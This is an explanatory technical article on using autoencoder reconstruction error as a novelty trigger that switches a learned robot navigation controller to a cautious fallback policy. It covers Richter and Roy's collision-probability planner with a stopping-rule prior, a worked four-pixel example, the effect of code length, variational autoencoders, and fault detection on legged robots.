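# Autoencoder reconstruction error as a novelty trigger for safe robot navigation

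## What a novelty trigger does on a robot

A novelty trigger is a safety mechanism for robots that drive with the help of a neural network. It checks the robot's sensor data, usually camera images, for signs that the surroundings differ from those in which the network was trained. If it finds any, it switches the robot to slower, more cautious driving. Many designs use an autoencoder for this check. An autoencoder is a second network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code alone. A poor reconstruction counts as evidence that the scene is new to the robot.

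The trigger addresses a problem that arises when a robot car that learned to drive in corridors enters a wood. *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) describes a simulation of such a trip. The planner chose among short manoeuvres by weighing the time each would take against an estimate, learned only from corridor data, of the probability that it would lead to a crash. On 25 random maps that joined corridors to forest, the car reached its goal in only 12% of trials. In the one run described in detail, it accelerated to full speed among the trees and crashed. The estimator had no relevant training examples and gave every manoeuvre the same 50% chance of a collision, so the planner compared them only on time and chose the fastest. With a cautious default added for situations without data, the car succeeded on all 25 maps.

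The estimator in that experiment averaged over stored examples that resembled the current situation, rather than using a neural network. It described each situation with four hand-written features, such as speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. This gave it a running count of relevant examples, which was 100 or more in surroundings like the training map and far fewer than one in surroundings of a different kind. A neural network that works from camera images has no such count. Its weights are fixed after training, and it outputs a steering angle or a crash probability for any array of pixels of the right size. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained only on pictures of highways, which still outputs steering angles when shown a narrow city street.

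Those angles may be wrong because training constrains the formula only around the training images. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) describe deep networks' predictions on novel inputs as erratic or unsafe, so they fitted a robot with an autoencoder.

Engineers call the view of the trees an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlikely to come from the process that produced the training data. "Novel" and "unfamiliar" mean the same thing here. A new photograph of the usual kind of corridor is familiar even though it isn't in the training set, because the same process could easily have produced it. A network trained on daytime camera images receives out-of-distribution inputs at night, even if the road has not changed.

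In safety engineering, a cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car, a drone or a surgical robot, in which computers sense and control something physical. An assurance monitor runs alongside the learned parts of such a system and reports whether they are working in the conditions for which their developers tested them. An autoencoder with an alarm attached is one kind of assurance monitor. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that these monitors matter because developers make their safety claims for a stated range of operating conditions, and nobody can assume that the claims hold outside that range.

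### The four working parts

The camera sends each image to two networks at once. One belongs to the learned controller, which drives the robot in familiar conditions. This network outputs a driving command, typically a steering angle. On some robots it instead predicts how likely each possible manoeuvre is to end in a collision, and a planner, also part of the learned controller, turns the predictions into a command.

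The autoencoder receives the same image and produces a rebuilt copy. The reconstruction error is a single number that measures how much the copy differs from the image, usually as the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The code in the middle of the autoencoder is much shorter than the image, so the network cannot preserve every pixel. It has to rely on regularities in the training images, so it tends to reconstruct scenes without those regularities poorly. Reconstruction error can also be used on data other than images. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies it to the gait of a four-legged robot. An autoencoder learns from data on the intact robot, and a reconstruction error above a threshold marks a sample as faulty.

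The alarm rule takes the error, or a run of recent errors, and outputs yes or no. The simplest rule is a threshold that developers set from the errors on familiar images. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) reports that Richter and Roy set theirs at the 99th percentile of errors on the training set, so about one training image in a hundred would have set off the alarm.

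The last component is the prior policy, the conservative behaviour that the robot falls back on. It receives the alarm and any sensor data it needs, and it drives the robot while the learned controller is out of use. Its caution does not come from the training data, so it stays cautious even where relevant training data is missing. In the 2015 simulations, the cautious default was a stopping rule under which a manoeuvre was presumed to carry some risk unless the car could still brake to a halt within free space. Such a rule makes the robot slower. A planner that obeys it slows from 4 metres per second to 1 as it nears a blind corner, whereas the learned planner of Richter and colleagues took the corner at 6.

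Other robots use different fallbacks. The small car in *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) makes an emergency stop, which succeeded in 87.5% of cases on a braking test bed. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) suggests a full mapping and localisation system, which is safer than the vision network but needs too much computation to run constantly. That paper's switching logic sends the fallback's command to the motors if the detector outputs 1, and the vision controller's command otherwise.

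In the basic design, the alarm depends only on the image, and neither the autoencoder nor the alarm rule receives anything from the learned controller.

### Familiar or unfamiliar, coping or failing

Whether an input is familiar and whether the controller copes with it are separate matters, so there are four cases.

| | Learned controller copes | Learned controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A car that learned in corridors drives down another corridor of the same kind. | A car misreads a road sign that was in its training images, because its network never learned that sign. |
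| **Unfamiliar input** | A car that learned under white ceilings enters a building with black ceilings and steers as well as before. | A car that learned in corridors enters a wood and speeds up among the trees. |

A trigger that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would stay silent in the corridor and sound in the wood, as it should. It would also sound under the black ceiling, where the robot gains nothing from slowing down. The ceiling is a harmless novelty, an unfamiliar feature of the input that leaves the controller's output good enough. The example comes from *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* by McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), who consider methods of this kind overly pessimistic because they ignore which parts of an image matter to the task. They contrast the ceiling with an obstacle the robot has never met, such as a traffic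 cone in a simulated environment whose training version contained none. The cone and the trees are both control-relevant novelties, unfamiliar features that make the controller's output worse.

The misread road sign is the more worrying case. Even a perfect novelty detector, in the strict sense of one that detects unfamiliar inputs, would not flag the sign, because it is familiar, and the car would drive on with a wrong reading. This is a missed danger, an input on which the learned controller fails and no alarm sounds. Hodge and colleagues treat such gaps as normal in learned models, because developers may tune the training for the highest overall score and end up with a network that has not learned one particular sign.

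Real detectors also make mistakes. A familiar image can have a large reconstruction error, perhaps because it is full of fine detail, and cause a false alarm. An unfamiliar image can have a small error, and if the controller fails on it, that is also a missed danger. In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2020), Chen, Yoon and Shao argue that detectors that compare an input with the training images can flag images the model would handle and accept images that look like the training set but lead to a poor prediction. Their example of the second problem is a road image for which the network correctly predicted a steering angle of 0 degrees. After an attacker changed the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, the network predicted 26 degrees.

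Stocco and colleagues observe that a false alarm annoys the driver without being dangerous, while a failure to detect an unexpected condition may end in a fatal crash. This is a reason to make the alarm sensitive, but a robot that falls back on its prior policy at every harmless visual change, such as new wallpaper, gets little benefit from its learned controller.

### The assumption behind the alarm

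The trigger depends on the assumption that the learned controller is unreliable on images that are hard to reconstruct. Stocco and colleagues explicitly state a version of this as their main working assumption. They suppose that a model trained on normal driving should perform worse as the car approaches unfamiliar conditions, and that the decline should give enough warning to act.

They give an example in which the assumption holds well, with driving getting worse as the error rose. A simulated car drove laps under NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steering network while a separate model computed the reconstruction error. In sunshine, the condition the network was trained in, the error was low. In light rain it rose moderately, and the car no longer kept to the centre of the road. In heavy rain at night it passed the threshold, and the car drove off the road. This is only one example, though, and rain is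 a convenient case because it changes the whole image and obscures the road at the same time.

The assumption is that a large reconstruction error means the image is unfamiliar, and that an unfamiliar image means the controller is unreliable. It is reasonable to expect some connection between the error and the controller's reliability. If both networks learned from the same images, they lack data for the same kinds of images, which may worsen both the reconstruction and the steering. But this is a correlation through a common cause, which can affect one network without affecting the other. For example, a black ceiling that is new to both networks worsens the reconstruction over a large part of the image but may not affect the steering.

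Training the autoencoder doesn't fix this, because it only adjusts the weights to make copies of images resemble the originals. It uses only images, with no steering angles or records of crashes and near misses. Suppose two controllers learned from the same corridor pictures, but one is competent and the other is badly trained. An autoencoder trained on those pictures would give each image the same error whichever controller was driving, so the alarm would go off on the same images and could not reveal that one of the cars was about to hit a wall.

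McAllister and colleagues write that reconstruction accuracy roughly indicates how far an image is from the training images, but does not capture uncertainty about whether the robot will collide, which is what matters in their case. The problem statement in the 2019 paper by Chen, Yoon and Shao includes the same limit. Their method aims to determine whether an input resembles the training data, not whether the network's output is correct.

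A detector can instead be trained on the controller's failures. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* trains a classifier on images labelled by whether they lead the whole system into failure. This targets failures directly, but the labels exist only for conditions that the developers could examine beforehand. As Stocco and colleagues point out, unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time. Anyone who had examples of them would use them to train a better controller. An autoencoder does not learn which images lead to failure, but this is also an advantage because it needs only ordinary driving data.

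### Why designers wanted a separate network

An option that needs fewer resources would be to estimate uncertainty from the learned controller itself. Established methods for this existed by 2017. An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, and disagreement among their outputs indicates uncertainty. In the bootstrap variant, each network learns from a different random resampling of the data. Dropout gets a similar effect from one network by repeating the prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

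Richter and Roy doubted that these methods would efficiently give accurate estimates for inputs very different from the training data. Training several networks on the same corridors doesn't ensure that they will disagree when shown trees, so they might all be confidently wrong. A separate autoencoder avoids this problem by modelling the inputs themselves. It also works with any driving network without changing it, which Stocco and colleagues count as an advantage of this kind of monitor.

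Later evidence counts against the doubt about ensembles. McAllister and colleagues tested several methods on recordings from a real remote-controlled car, with training data from one building and test data from another. Each method decided when the car should call for human help, and the researchers assumed that help always prevented the crash. When each method was set so that the car drove itself 50% of the time, a bootstrap ensemble prevented 89.6% of crashes, a form of dropout 82.0%, and a single network with no uncertainty estimate 85.3%. Another trigger used only how improbable an image was under a variational autoencoder (a relative of the plain autoencoder whose code is a probability distribution). This score is closely related to reconstruction error, and the trigger prevented 23.6% of crashes. Calling for help at random half the time should prevent about half of the crashes, so the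 images with the worst scores seem to have been mostly the wrong ones to flag.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the novelty trigger. Richter and Roy wanted it to separate unfamiliar surroundings from familiar ones, but every test image came from the unfamiliar building, so the trigger had to rank unfamiliar images by danger. A second building with corridors also differs much less from the training data than a wood does. Their doubt about ensembles concerned inputs very different from anything in training, and a result from one car in one new building does not settle how ensembles behave on such inputs.

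## How an autoencoder's error measures unfamiliarity

Autoencoders have been used to recognise familiar inputs since at least 1995. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) wanted to sort examples into two classes when they had few or no examples of one. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both classes because it learns what separates them. The researchers instead trained an autoencoder on the positive class alone, expecting it to reconstruct new members of that class accurately and everything else badly. Their system, Hippo, followed a 1993 model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory. According to a follow-up paper, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, the autoencoder was more accurate than a conventionally trained network on two of three real-world problems and equally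 accurate on the third.

*A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction* (Petsche et al., 1995) applied the same idea to electric motors. In laboratory tests, the network's reconstruction error was small on measurements from healthy motors and larger on measurements from a faulty motor.

### Training and scoring

An image with n pixel values is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The encoder turns this list into a latent code of k numbers, where k is usually much smaller than n. The decoder turns the code into a copy r = (r₁, …, rₙ). The squared reconstruction error is

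error(x) = (x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (xₙ − rₙ)²

Training reduces the average of this error over the training images. The robot then uses the same formula to compute a novelty score for each new image. Dividing the sum by n gives the mean squared error, which ranks images of the same size in the same order as the sum does.

The score can use a different formula from the one used in training. In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021) trained on squared differences but scored images by the average absolute difference. Other designers use structural similarity, which compares local patterns instead of single pixels.

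The formula gives every pixel the same weight, so a pixel of ceiling counts as much as a pixel of an obstacle. Squaring makes large differences dominate, so one pixel that is wrong by 10 units adds as much to the error as a hundred pixels each wrong by 1.

Errors on the training images are a poor guide to the errors to expect on new normal images. In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) measured errors on chest X-rays. The errors were smallest on the normal scans used in training, larger on new normal scans, and largest on abnormal scans. A threshold based on training errors will therefore cause more false alarms than its designers intended. A calibration set of familiar examples kept out of training gives a better estimate.

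### The linear case

A linear autoencoder uses only matrix multiplication, so we can work out its best weights by hand. Let x now stand for the difference between an image and the average training image. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix A to produce the code, and the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix B, so r = BAx. Every copy is therefore a weighted sum of the k columns of B. If we treat each image as a point in n-dimensional space, all the copies lie on a flat surface through the origin, called a subspace, with at most k dimensions.

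For any given subspace, the copy with the smallest squared error is the point p of the subspace nearest to x. Let u₁, …, uₖ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. Then

p = (u₁·x)u₁ + … + (uₖ·x)uₖ

where u·x is the dot product, which measures how far x extends in the direction u. A linear autoencoder can produce exactly this copy by using the k dot products as its code. The line from x to p is perpendicular to the subspace, so by Pythagoras' theorem

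error(x) = ‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² − (u₁·x)² − … − (uₖ·x)²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x.

The best subspace is the one with the smallest average training error. Because ‖x‖² is the same for every subspace, the error is smallest when the average of the subtracted terms is largest. The best subspace therefore contains as much as possible of the variation among the training images.

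Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₙ, ordered by the variance of the training images along each, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. These directions and variances are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A subspace with perpendicular unit basis vectors u₁, …, uₖ captures variance w₁λ₁ + … + wₙλₙ, where wᵢ = (u₁·vᵢ)² + … + (uₖ·vᵢ)². Each weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k, so the captured variance is largest when the k largest variances have weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The best linear autoencoder therefore projects each image onto the first k principal components, v₁, …, vₖ. Its average training error is the variance it leaves out, λₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ, and its error on a new image is the squared distance from the learned subspace.

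A four-pixel camera illustrates what this distance includes and leaves out. Suppose the first two pixels view the left wall of a corridor and the last two view the right wall. Pixel values give brightness relative to mid-grey, so negative values are dark. In training, each wall was evenly lit, so every image had the form (a, a, b, b), with a and b spread evenly between −3 and 3. These images lie in the plane spanned by (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1). Their average is zero, so no mean needs to be subtracted. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code learns this plane and rebuilds any image by replacing each pixel with the average of its pair.

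The robot's camera records (2,2,0,0). Someone then hangs a poster on the right wall that adds (0,0,3,−3), so the camera records (2,2,3,−3). The right-hand pair still averages 0, so the autoencoder's copy is (2,2,0,0) and the error is 3² + (−3)² = 18. Suppose the learned controller steers by the difference in average brightness between the two walls. The poster doesn't change either average, so the steering stays the same and the poster is harmless despite the error of 18.

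Then a lamp lights up the left wall, and the camera records (10,10,0,0), more than three times as bright as any wall in training. The two values in each pair equal their average, so the autoencoder copies the image perfectly and the error is 0. But the walls now differ in brightness by 10, when they never differed by more than 6 in training. Nobody knows how the controller will steer on such an input. If the robot hits the wall, the trigger will have missed the danger and given the image the lowest possible novelty score. The error measures only how far an image is from the plane, not how far along the plane it lies from the training images.

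### Nonlinear networks and the size of the code

Practical autoencoders apply nonlinear functions between their layers, so the surface that contains the copies can curve. A short code can therefore capture changes that no flat surface of the same dimension would fit well, such as the shifting view of a corridor as the robot turns. The error is at least the squared distance from the image to the surface, and it may be larger because the encoder may not pick the nearest point. Training shapes the surface only around the training images. Elsewhere, the surface may pass through regions without any, and new images near it there get small errors, as the brightly lit wall did.

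Cai and colleagues point out that a network that copied every input perfectly would satisfy the training objective but detect no anomalies. Detection requires the network to rebuild normal images well and abnormal ones badly, but the training objective only covers rebuilding normal images well.

Cai and colleagues prove that an autoencoder can't copy every input perfectly if its code is less than half as long as the layers on either side. Their proof treats the steps into and out of the code as linear. The subspace argument gives a stronger result in that setting, because a code of k numbers can reproduce only k dimensions, so any code shorter than the adjoining layers makes it impossible to copy every input. The network may still copy a particular poster or obstacle, and Cai and colleagues saw their networks reconstruct some abnormal regions.

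The length of the code involves a trade-off. If the code is too short, it can't represent ordinary differences between familiar images, such as whether a door is open. Familiar images then have large errors and cause false alarms unless developers raise the threshold, which makes the alarm miss more unfamiliar images. If the code is too long, it can also represent features that were absent from the training images, so unfamiliar images have small errors and the alarm misses them.

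Cai and colleagues measured the effect on four sets of medical scans. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scan has a larger error than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Brain scans (BraTS2021) |
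|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code of four numbers worked best on both sets of X-rays, but on the Brain Tumor scans it did much worse than a code of 32. With a single number, the AUC on those scans fell well below 0.5, so the abnormal scans were usually easier to rebuild than the normal ones. Cai and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that an ideal code holds all the information in a normal image and none specific to the abnormality, so more varied normal images need a longer code. By the same reasoning, a robot that crosses a whole city should need a longer code than one that stays in similar corridors.

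Other fields show much the same pattern. Mantegazza and colleagues used camera frames from indoor robots, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Longer codes reduced the error on both normal and anomalous frames, and a medium-length code of 16 numbers separated the two best. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compared codes of 4, 8 and 12 numbers on particle-collision data. In the ordinary autoencoder, longer codes improved reconstruction but generally worsened detection. A spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses, handled longer codes better.

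Some evidence suggests that an autoencoder doesn't need a short code to detect anomalies. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, Yong and Brintrup (2022) removed this restriction either by making the code at least as long as the input or by adding skip connections, which carry information from encoder to decoder around the code. Neither change produced a network that simply copied its input. In a test with everyday photographs as the familiar images and house numbers as the anomalies, the best restricted network scored 0.696 and the best unrestricted one scored 0.849. Yong and Brintrup suggest that the nonlinear layers and the ordinary training procedure are enough to prevent perfect copying.

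Most of that gain came from the skip connections. For the plain autoencoder, a longer code alone raised the AUC only from 0.686 to 0.692, while skip connections alone raised it to 0.816. But when the familiar images showed clothing and the anomalies were handwritten digits, skip connections reduced the plain autoencoder's score from 0.986 to 0.912. In both tests, the anomalies were entirely different kinds of pictures from the familiar images. The medical results are probably a closer guide for robots, because an obstacle in a corridor is more like a lesion, which changes a small part of an otherwise normal scan.

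All of these comparisons relied on labelled anomalies to find the best design. A developer who has only familiar images can't repeat them, and choosing the network with the lowest error on those images would favour long codes. The practical solution is to collect some stand-in anomalies, but how well the chosen code length works then depends on how closely they resemble what the robot will eventually meet.

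### Variational autoencoders and three different scores

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) usually gives a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each of the k numbers in the code, which together define a probability distribution over codes. The decoder receives a code z drawn at random from this distribution. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the standard objective, which training maximises:

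L(x) = average of log p(x|z) over codes z drawn from q(z|x) − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes z for the image x, and p(x|z) is the probability density that the decoder assigns to x when the code is z. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the code.

The first part is the reconstruction term. If p(x|z) is a Gaussian centred on the decoder's copy, with variance 1, then log p(x|z) equals minus half the squared error, plus a constant. Maximising this probability is then equivalent to minimising the squared error, as Yong and Brintrup note. The term is higher for codes that contain enough detail to rebuild the image.

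The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For Gaussians it is half the sum, over the k numbers, of μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ². This is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and the code then contains no information about the image. It grows when the means move away from 0 or the standard deviations shrink, and the encoder needs both to give different images distinguishable codes. This penalty limits how much information the code can carry, even when k is large. Without it, the standard deviations could shrink towards zero, leaving an ordinary autoencoder.

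A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β to strengthen or weaken that penalty. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) trained 12 of these models, with β from 0.1 to 100 and codes of 20, 64 or 256 numbers. Models with weaker constraints reconstructed healthy images better but detected anomalies worse. The paper chooses β = 10 and a 64-number code as a compromise, and warns against selecting a model only by its error on healthy images.

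A VAE offers at least three novelty scores, which can disagree. Reconstruction error uses only the first term of the objective. Cai and Koutsoukos use this score, so the KL term affects it only through training. The second score is the full objective with its sign reversed, which also raises the score of images with unusual codes. The third is the likelihood p(x), the density the model assigns to the image, averaged over every code the prior allows. Calculating the likelihood exactly normally takes too much computation, but L(x) never exceeds log p(x), so developers often use the objective instead.

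In the four-pixel camera example, the full objective detects both the lamp and the poster, while the reconstruction error alone misses the lamp. If the encoder scales its code so that the training images have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, one code number for the lamp image (10,10,0,0) is about 5.8, and its square alone adds about 17 to the KL term. The most extreme training value, a = 3, adds 1.5. The KL term doesn't register the poster, because (2,2,3,−3) and (2,2,0,0) have the same code, but the reconstruction term does. In a nonlinear network, though, the encoder may give an unfamiliar image an ordinary code, and then the KL term doesn't help detect it.

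Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, compared reconstruction error with the likelihood of an image's code, using images from a wheeled robot in office and university corridors. The anomalies were of 16 types, ranging from puddles and screws to a misaligned camera. An ordinary autoencoder with a 128-number code had an AUC of 0.67 when scored by squared error and 0.64 by absolute error. A second model, trained to estimate how probable each code was among the codes of normal images, reached 0.73, although its score could not reflect anything the encoder had discarded. The comparison favours scoring an image by where it lies on the learned surface, but it rests on a single training run of the autoencoder.

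### Cameras and body sensors

An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, and a small obstacle affects few of them. If the obstacle changes 40 numbers by half of the brightness range, it adds less to the mean squared error than changing every number by 3% of the range, assuming the autoencoder reproduces neither change. Sensors in the robot's body produce far fewer numbers, and nearly all of them depend on how the robot is moving, so there is less harmless variation to mask a fault in the body.

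*Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, published in April 2026, uses four measurements for each leg: position, velocity and the currents in two hip motors. The data came from 170 trials in which a four-legged robot covered one or two metres by pronking, a gait in which all four legs push off together. The robot was intact in 70 trials and missing a leg in the other 100. The encoder's layers had 8, 4 and 2 units, so the code was two numbers.

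The researchers split the intact data 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets, and used the damaged data only for validation and testing. In one passage they write that the model also trained on failures, which contradicts their account of the method. They set the threshold at the mean training error plus x standard deviations. They chose x by trying different values, and prioritised recognising damage over avoiding false alarms.

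| Missing leg | Intact samples correctly passed | Damaged samples correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left front | 84.39% | 99.89% |
| Right front | 82.48% | 96.86% |

The detector missed very little damage, but it flagged about one intact sample in six. The sensors recorded 60 readings a second, so if each reading counts as a sample, a healthy robot would set off around ten false alarms every second. A usable alarm would have to combine many readings. The paper gives no results for the two back legs, and the analysis ran offline. Tuning x also required data from damaged robots, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch faults that nobody anticipated.

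The same kind of threshold can be much stricter. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) sets it using only engine-sensor data from the training set and gives 2.5 standard deviations above the mean as an example. If errors followed a bell curve, that threshold would flag about 0.6% of healthy samples, while the legged robot's false-alarm rates would correspond to a threshold only about one standard deviation above the mean.

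Having few sensor values doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder will detect unfamiliar states well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander whose state consists of eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. Across nine kinds of disturbance, the autoencoder ranked fifth with an average AUC of 0.705, and it was not the best detector for any of them. A model that predicted the next state from the current state and the lander's action had the highest average, 0.874.

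One of the disturbances delayed the sensor readings by up to ten time steps. Each delayed state was ordinary in itself, so a detector that scores states one at a time could not detect the delay.

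## The Richter and Roy robot: a learned collision predictor with a safe prior

Richter and Roy's 2017 robot, which used an autoencoder, was based on an earlier planner that recognised unfamiliar places by counting training examples. Richter and colleagues built that planner in 2015 for a radio-controlled car that had to cross an unknown building as quickly as possible. The car mapped its surroundings with a laser scanner as it drove, so it knew only the parts of the building it had already seen.

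Nobody knows how likely each possible floor plan is among real buildings, so the planner can't use those probabilities to calculate how often a corridor like the present one continues around the corner. Treating every floor plan as equally likely doesn't help, because most arrangements of filled and empty squares look nothing like a building. Richter and colleagues therefore trained an estimator for the probability that a manoeuvre leaves the car unable to avoid a crash.

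### Choosing a manoeuvre

The car had a fixed library of manoeuvres, each of which reached two metres ahead at a particular speed and steering angle. The planner gave a cost to every manoeuvre a that cleared the known obstacles:

cost(a) = T(a) + H(a) + J × P(a)

T(a) is the time the manoeuvre takes. H(a) is a rough estimate of the time from the end of the manoeuvre to the goal. P(a) is the estimated probability that a crash becomes unavoidable, and J is the penalty for a crash. The planner started the manoeuvre with the lowest objective value, updated the map from the next laser scan and chose again.

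The planner calculated H(a) by searching a grid for the shortest route to the goal. The search treated unseen space as open and assumed that the car would keep its current speed. Both time terms therefore favour driving fast into unseen space, and only P(a) can account for the risk of hitting something there.

### Blending data with a stopping rule

The estimator had a forerunner with no safeguard for unfamiliar places. Richter, Ware and Roy (2014), in *High-Speed Autonomous Navigation of Unknown Environments using Learned Probabilities of Collision*, used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the situation by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 250 simulated drives through one map. On three new maps, the car took 19% to 26% less time to reach its goal than a conservative planner that could always stop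 within known free space. It succeeded in 94% to 100% of trials, against 92% to 100% for the conservative planner. (A car that can always stop may still get stuck, so the conservative planner's failures need not have been crashes.)

Logistic regression applies the same weights to every input. Far from the training data, the weighted sum can become very large or very negative, which puts the estimated probability close to 1 or 0. The output doesn't indicate that the estimate is an extrapolation.

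The 2015 planner relied on stored examples instead. To make each one, a simulator placed the car at a random position in a known map, generated the laser scan it would receive there and picked a manoeuvre that looked clear. A search through the full map then tried to continue for another three manoeuvres, or six metres, without hitting anything. If it failed, the example counted as a collision. For instance, a car that enters a hairpin bend on the inside of the turn at about 8 metres per second cannot get round it.

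For a new situation, the estimate is

P = (α + k₁y₁ + … + k_N y_N) / (α + β + k₁ + … + k_N)

where yᵢ is 1 if example i was a collision and 0 if it wasn't. The weight kᵢ measures how closely the example resembles the new situation, and it falls to 0 for examples that are different enough. The sum of the weights is the effective number of nearby examples.

α and β are pseudo-counts of collisions and safe outcomes, assumed before any data is used. Together they define the prior. Richter and colleagues set α + β to 5, so the prior has as much influence as five perfectly matching examples. If a new situation has n nearby examples, the data has a weight of n/(n + 5) in the estimate, and the prior has the rest.

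The split between α and β depends on whether the car can stop within the known free space ahead. If it can, α is 0 and so is the prior probability of a collision. Otherwise, α is greater than 0. The car needs much more free space at higher speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, but 8 metres to stop from 8 metres per second.

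As an illustration, suppose that a fast manoeuvre breaks the stopping rule, and that the designers have given such manoeuvres 4 presumed collisions out of 5. In a familiar corridor, the planner finds 100 nearby examples, 2 of which were collisions, so the estimate is (4 + 2)/(5 + 100) = 6/105, or about 0.06. In a wood, it finds the equivalent of 0.1 nearby examples and no collisions, so the estimate is 4/5.1, or about 0.78. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the stopping rule in the wood, but very little in the corridor.

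Between these extremes the estimate changes smoothly. If none of the nearby examples was a collision, the estimate is 0.04 with 100 examples, 0.16 with 20 and 0.40 with 5. Richter and colleagues found that the exact size of the prior made little difference when the number of nearby examples was much larger or much smaller than that size. Setting the prior's size to 5 matters in places that somewhat resemble the training data, where the two numbers are closer.

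The car uses these probabilities in the cost formula to choose a manoeuvre. Suppose, again for illustration, that the fast manoeuvre would get the car to its goal in 3.5 seconds and a slow one in 6, and that the crash penalty is 10 seconds. The car could stop after the slow manoeuvre, so that manoeuvre's prior probability of a collision is 0.

| | Fast manoeuvre | Slow manoeuvre | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
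| Corridor, with data and prior | 3.5 + 10 × 0.06 = 4.1 | 6 + 10 × 0.01 = 6.1 | Fast |
| Wood, with data and prior | 3.5 + 10 × 0.78 = 11.3 | 6 + 10 × 0 = 6 | Slow |
| Wood, without the prior | 3.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 8.5 | 6 + 10 × 0.5 = 11 | Fast |

The collision estimate for the slow manoeuvre in the corridor is 0.01, assuming one collision among 100 nearby examples. The last row reproduces the crash among the trees because the risks are equal and cancel out of the comparison.

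The stopping rule in this design is a soft constraint. If the crash penalty were 3 seconds instead of 10, the fast manoeuvre in the wood would total about 5.9 seconds and the slow one 6, so the car would speed through the trees even with its prior fully in force. Richter and colleagues say that the prior activates a conventional stopping constraint only if J is large enough.

The count of nearby examples also depends on the features. The method assumes that two situations with the same four feature values carry the same risk. A corridor with an oily floor has the same distances and speeds as a dry one, so the planner would find many nearby examples and rely on them.

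### What the 2015 trials showed

Richter and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in 1,600 simulated runs across 25 random corridor maps. One version used both data and the prior, one used only data, and one used only the prior. All three crashed in every run when the crash penalty was very low, and none crashed when it was above 0.25 on the paper's scale.

At a penalty of 0.25, the two versions with training data drove about 80% faster than the baseline planner, which always kept enough known free space to stop. They broke this stopping rule by an average of 5.75 metres, so the extra speed depended on correct predictions about space the car hadn't seen. The prior made no visible difference to speed there, as the designers intended where data was plentiful. But 0.25 is at the edge of the safe range, and finding that edge took many simulated crashes. A designer who couldn't allow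 that many crashes would have to choose a higher penalty and might lose some of the speed.

The main evidence that the prior helps comes from the mixed corridor-and-forest maps, which the researchers ran with a penalty of 0.5. The planner succeeded 12% of the time without the prior and 100% of the time with it, a gap far too large to be chance. Its true success rate with the prior could still be below 100%, because a planner that failed on one map in ten would have about a 7% chance of succeeding on 25 in a row.

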